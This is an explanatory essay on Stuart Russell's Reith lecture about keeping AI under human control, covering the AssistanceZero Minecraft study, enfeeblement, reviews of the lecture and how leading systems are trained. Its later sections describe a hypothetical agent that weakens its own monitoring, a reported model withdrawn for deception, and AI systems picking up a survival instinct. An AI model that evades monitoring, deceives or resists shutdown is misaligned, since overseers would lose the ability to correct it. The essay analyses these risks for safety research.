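For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Russell, studies a much larger one in a version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. A person sees the plan of a house and starts building it, while the assistant, which can't see the plan, has to infer it from what she does. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types, which allows more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct change either of them makes and lose one for each wrong change.

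An assistant trained with PPO, a standard learning method, learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses lost points. Even after careful tuning, it built only 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero does better by separating prediction from action. A neural network predicts what the finished house looks like and what the person will do next, and a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero uses those predictions to choose a move. This assistant built 27 per cent of the house, and the simulated person it worked with needed 158 building actions instead of 200.

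To train such an assistant, the team needed a simulated person who behaved like a real one. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several simulations with how real people built alone:

| Builder | House complete after 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| Simulation trained to maximise its score (PPO) | 99% |
| Simulation that imitates people | 41% |
| Simulation that combines imitation with planning | 75% |
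| Real people | 80% |

The score-maximising simulations were far too good at building and poor at predicting what people would do, and assistants trained with them performed worst. This supports Russell's point about the chess player, because a machine that assumes people are nearly perfect learns to help someone unlike any real person. The team used the combined simulation for the rest of the work.

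They then compared AssistanceZero with two methods modelled on ordinary AI training. One assistant learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, much as a code-completion tool does. The other received further training to imitate an expert human helper. Working alone, the simulated person needed 245 actions. With the two ordinary assistants, the person needed 240 and 241, and with AssistanceZero, 179.

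Sixteen people took part in the final trial. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order varied so that practice would not favour one condition. Participants rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed others like them.

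The experiment shows that size alone doesn't rule out assistance games. It didn't test the harder problems in this section, because each builder had one fixed goal and could see it on the screen. Nobody's preferences conflicted or changed, and the designers supplied a collection of houses from which the assistant could learn what kinds of goal to expect. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's outputs. They explain that more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and that it is unclear how anyone would judge whether a step left was more helpful than a step up.

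### Enfeeblement

Russell sees a danger even if researchers solve all of this and machines reliably do what people prefer. He illustrates it with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live in underground rooms where a vast machine provides food, air, music and conversation. Over the generations they forget how it works, and when it breaks down they cannot repair it. The machine has no hostile aims, and people gave up their independence because doing so was comfortable.

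Russell says that people today would call such a future undesirable, so machines that served their preferences might stand back and let people do things for themselves. But he calls the slope toward enfeeblement "very slippery indeed", because exertion is tiring and people are short-sighted, so they may design machines that are "just a little more helpful than they would otherwise wish to be".

A machine that serves people's preferences could prevent enfeeblement or cause it, depending on what it learns from their requests for help. Suppose a woman saves effort worth 1 today by handing over a task, but loses skills worth 3 over the rest of her life. If she gives the future only a quarter of its proper weight, she values that loss at 0.75 and asks for help. By her own preferences about her whole life, each request leaves her worse off by 2, so a machine that understood her would offer to teach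 her instead. But another woman who really valued the skills at only 0.75 would make the same request. To tell them apart, the machine needs other evidence, such as what they say when they think about their lives as a whole. The written record contains a good deal of that evidence, including Forster's story.

A machine that understood her correctly could still fail to protect her. If it defers to her, she can insist on the help, and if it refuses, she can switch to a product that will help. Her children may grow up with such products and never want the skill, and then serving their preferences would not require preserving it. One remedy is for people to decide in advance that a machine should withhold help, as a smoker might ask a friend to hide the cigarettes. That works only if they can't easily cancel the instruction later, which conflicts with Russell's aim of keeping machines open to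 correction.

Designers can also accidentally leave the value of human effort out of the reward. The Minecraft assistant gets the same reward for a correct block whether it or the person places it, and Laidlaw and colleagues measure success partly by how little the person has to do. That is reasonable for building a toy house, but a tutor trained the same way would do the student's homework. Laidlaw and colleagues also warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own actions might have an incentive to stop the person from acting.

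People don't always mind losing a skill, and few regret no longer having to wash clothes by hand. But enfeeblement could undo a solution to the control problem that worked at first if people lose the skills needed to supervise machines. In the off-switch game, the more often a person makes mistakes, the less reason a machine has to defer to her. So as people lose the ability to judge a machine's plans, the machine has less reason to consult them.

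There is already some evidence of skill loss among doctors. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. It compares only examinations done without the AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. It also covers a single task over a few months and does not show whether the skill returns with practice.

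Those doctors had years of experience before the AI arrived, whereas schoolchildren may hand a skill over to AI before they have acquired it. In the ERR interview, as Daily Baltic summarises it, Russell said that children who give AI tasks that require a lot of thinking can quickly lose independent mental abilities. The summary cites no data for this. He said that a useful AI tutor should motivate pupils and adapt to how each of them learns, rather than just provide answers. Such a tutor would be a small example of a machine that holds back help for people's good, and it would have to compete for pupils with chatbots that just give the answer.

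## How the lecture was received and whether its proposal was taken up

Few reviews discuss the fourth lecture on its own. The radio columns in The Herald and the Church Times (*Radio review*, 2021) covered the first lecture, and most longer responses discussed the series as a whole.

### Reviews and responses

The most direct reply to the fourth lecture came from Adrian Hilton, who directs the University of Surrey's institute for people-centred AI. In the university's *Firebreaks to involve human decision making are crucial to safe AI systems*, he asked for more robust controls than Russell's "three-pronged approach". His statement is undated and refers only to that morning's lecture, but he was almost certainly responding to the broadcast of 22 December. The three principles belong to the fourth lecture, and Hilton had already responded to the third lecture, on work, in the university's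 *Teamwork between people and machines crucial to future of AI* (2021).

Hilton's firebreaks are points at which a machine must check with people before continuing. Because people are flawed, he also wants these checks to challenge them, so that they don't just take the easy option. For Russell's example of machines that look after children, Hilton says parents should limit the machine's responsibility and oversee the values it teaches, as they would with a private tutor.

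In Russell's design the machine works out whether asking a person is worthwhile, whereas a firebreak makes it ask regardless. If the machine in the off-switch game is 99 per cent sure its action is good, and the person errs one time in twenty, it estimates that acting is worth 49 points and asking 47, so it acts. If the true probability is only 60 per cent, acting is worth 10 points and asking 27.5. A compulsory check therefore loses 2 points when the machine's confidence is justified and gains 17.5 when it is misplaced, so the check is worthwhile if the machine is that overconfident more than about one time in ten. But a machine with a fixed objective has the same reason to get round a firebreak as to disable an off switch, so Hilton's checks would work best as an addition to Russell's design.

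The day after the broadcast, the BBC released *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI* (2021), a Curious Cases companion programme on the fourth lecture. Adam Rutherford and Hannah Fry presented it, and according to Global Player their guests were Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute and Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem*. The questions in the programme's description include whether a very long list of rules or broad moral principles should govern an AI, and whose morals to pick. Russell proposes that designers write down neither rules nor principles and instead let the machine learn what people prefer.

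Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) appeared on the day of the fourth broadcast but discusses the whole series. Its reviewer, who attended the first lecture, doubts that general-purpose AI is a clear goal. The reviewer argues that no known mind is a set of abilities that designers can add or leave out at will, so a machine with all human abilities might also need human feelings and perhaps consciousness. People would then owe it moral consideration. The reviewer also asks why anyone would want a single machine to design bridges, cook dinner and teach reading.

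Russell's definition avoids much of this difficulty because it concerns what a system can do, whatever kind of mind it has. Developers have since found a large market for single models that write code, translate and tutor, which helps explain why anyone would want one machine for everything.

The review asks of the three principles, "Will that work?" and recalls that Asimov's stories mostly showed how his laws could go wrong. The comparison only partly fits, because Asimov's laws can conflict with each other, while only the first of Russell's principles gives the machine an aim. The other two describe what it knows at the start and how it learns more. Russell's machine could still fail because of a wrong prior or a wrong theory of human error, but neither failure would be a conflict between rules.

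Keith Scott's *Reith, Russell, and the Robots* criticises the second lecture, on AI in warfare, partly for its format. Scott found that Russell spoke for almost 43 minutes, about 74 per cent of the broadcast, while ten questioners shared about seven. He argues that this made a campaigner's case against autonomous weapons look like an open debate. The fourth lecture, in Newcastle, also ended with questions. Fitton quotes one exchange from the series but doesn't say whether it took place there. Someone asked whether every AI centre should have a resident philosopher or ethicist, and Russell replied that what works is "a real conversation" between designers and ethicists.

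### The case for adoption

Russell's principles help only if the people who build AI follow them. In June 2022 the Socialist Standard, the magazine of the Socialist Party of Great Britain, published a short summary of all four lectures, *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*. According to its account of the fourth lecture, Russell thinks businesses have a strong financial interest in following the principles, because a disaster would bring bad press and large payouts. But they also gain from being first to market, so he wants codes of conduct.

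In his essay, Russell adds that one company's failure would damage its whole industry, so other companies have a reason to support strict standards early. He sees a small-scale precedent in phone apps, which must meet software standards that a machine can check.

These incentives can make companies want a rule without making them follow it voluntarily. Suppose two companies each choose between building a safe design and skipping the safeguards to launch sooner. If they make the same choice, each earns 10. If only one skips the safeguards, it earns 15 and its rival 2. Each company that skips them also adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that costs both companies 20, an expected loss of 2 apiece. A company's expected earnings are then:

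| | Rival builds safely | Rival skips safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds safely | 10 | 0 |
| Company skips safeguards | 13 | 6 |

A company earns more by skipping the safeguards, whatever its rival does, but both companies earn more if neither skips them than if both do. They would therefore both gain from a code that binds them, but would be tempted to break it if nobody enforced it.

David Souter, reflecting on the series for the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, called Russell's ending relatively optimistic. Russell expects governments to cooperate because they have more to gain by sharing the technology, but Souter pointed to the competition between the United States and China, and to the many countries in the global South that have little say in how others manage AI. He also noted that much human decision-making, including that of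 the governments and corporations leading AI, does not yet reflect people's diverse needs as Russell wants machines to.

Even if every established company obeyed a code, someone determined to do harm could ignore it. Russell is "less sanguine" about enforcement than about agreement. He imagines a "Dr. Evil" who wants to take over the world, removes the safety catch and deploys a badly designed system that destroys the world instead. He compares this to malware, which nobody has managed to eliminate. In Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune*, the solution is to ban all intelligent machines, and Russell hopes that institutions capable of controlling malware could make a less drastic solution possible. The theorems about deference don't help here, since they apply only to machines whose builders wanted them to defer.

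### How developers train leading systems

Leading developers have not built their systems on Russell's proposal. They first train a neural network to predict text, then show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

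Developers then adjust the first network to produce answers that score highly. For programming and mathematics, they often use a program that tests the code or checks the final answer and awards points if it passes.

Training on ratings resembles Russell's third principle because the scores come from human behaviour. The formula is a form of Boltzmann rationality, since it assumes that raters seldom prefer a much worse answer but often prefer a slightly worse one.

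Training with a reward model lacks explicit uncertainty about the objective. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a blunt answer to a medical question and 40 per cent prefer a gentle one. The reward model scores the blunt answer about 0.4 higher, and training pushes the network towards bluntness for everyone. A machine playing an assistance game could infer from the same ratings a 40 per cent chance that a particular patient wants a gentle answer, and ask her which she prefers.

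Russell's essay describes the main difference between the standard model and his own as the flow of information about preferences while the machine is running. A chatbot gets some of this information from its users' instructions, and it may ask a question when a request is unclear, but it does so because training has rewarded that behaviour. The network may have learned something about how unsure it should be of a user's wishes, but the method does not guarantee that this uncertainty will make it defer. Automatic grading is even further from Russell's proposal, because the developer fixes the test and anything the test leaves out does not affect the grade.

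The field has also developed differently from how Russell expected. In 2022 he thought that AI would probably move away from relying on deep learning alone over the next decade, though he admitted that many disagreed. He expected modular systems based on logic and probability, into which designers could write uncertainty about preferences directly. So far, developers still rely on large trained networks. In the *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Russell calls such networks only a piece of the puzzle, partly because they could not stop to think about a hard question. Models that reason at length before answering do not have that limit, and some were already available when he spoke. In the abstract for the talk, Russell (2025) described assistance games as an approach that "seems promising" but leaves open questions. The Minecraft assistant published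 that year is still a research demonstration.

### An agent that weakens its own monitoring

Developers also use these networks to run agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent could take a routine instruction as permission to weaken the monitoring its developer relies on to catch misbehaviour.

Such a case would fit one part of Russell's argument. Like his coffee-fetching robot, the agent would act without ill will, simply because something stood in the way of its task. The case would also show that safeguards can fail even when the developer has strong commercial reasons to maintain them.

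But Russell's argument is about a machine that foresees being stopped and acts to prevent it. An agent might weaken the monitoring because it misread its instructions, with no aim of avoiding oversight, so the developer would need evidence of how the agent had reasoned to know which had happened.

The case also would not test Russell's remedy unless the developer had designed the agent to be uncertain about its objective. Such an agent would have a reason to ask before acting. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that its instructions allow it to weaken the monitoring. Doing so would save work worth 1 if allowed, but cause harm worth 50 if not. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1, while asking someone who answers correctly has an expected value of 0.9. The agent would still have to recognise that its instructions were ambiguous and that the harm could be serious.

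### Russell's position in late 2026

Shortly before Russell gave an interview in October 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in the interview, which The Information published as *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

Russell was rejecting something narrower than his own proposal, although the headline of InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), suggests he had given up on the proposal itself. According to the summary, he said he had first used the term "alignment" for machines' goals in 2014 and now regretted it, because he thinks it leads people to believe that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable.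 He also considers it a mistake to think that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

Under the lecture's three principles, a machine doesn't need a complete account of people's preferences, but it must allow for the gaps in the account it has. Russell had been frustrated before by how people use the word "alignment." Nathan Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI* that Russell had objected to an essay in Noema magazine for presenting a "strawman" version of alignment.

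Russell's position on regulation changed. In 2022 he wrote that researchers had to agree on designs before policymakers could know what to require. In the 2026 interview he criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development, and called instead for mandatory state certification of models before release, as with passenger aircraft. A regulator could start certifying models before researchers agree on a design, by rejecting any model whose developer cannot show that it is safe.

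In November Russell warned about AI agents at a summit in Delhi. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026) reported his view that systems that learn from people are acquiring a drive to survive. Later that month, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) linked incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to his question about who stays in control of increasingly autonomous agents.

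The lecture itself raises the question of control, but the survival instinct adds a second route to the danger. The coffee-fetching robot protects itself only so that it can complete its task. A system that imitates people could acquire a survival instinct that nobody intended to give it, and might keep that instinct even when surviving didn't help with its task.

Russell's third principle calls for machines to learn from human behaviour in a different way. A machine that watches someone eat lunch should learn that she gets hungry, without becoming hungry itself. Likewise, it should learn from people's efforts to stay alive that they want to live, but value its own survival only insofar as it is useful to them. Training a network to predict human text does not by itself ensure that it learns about human desires without acquiring them.
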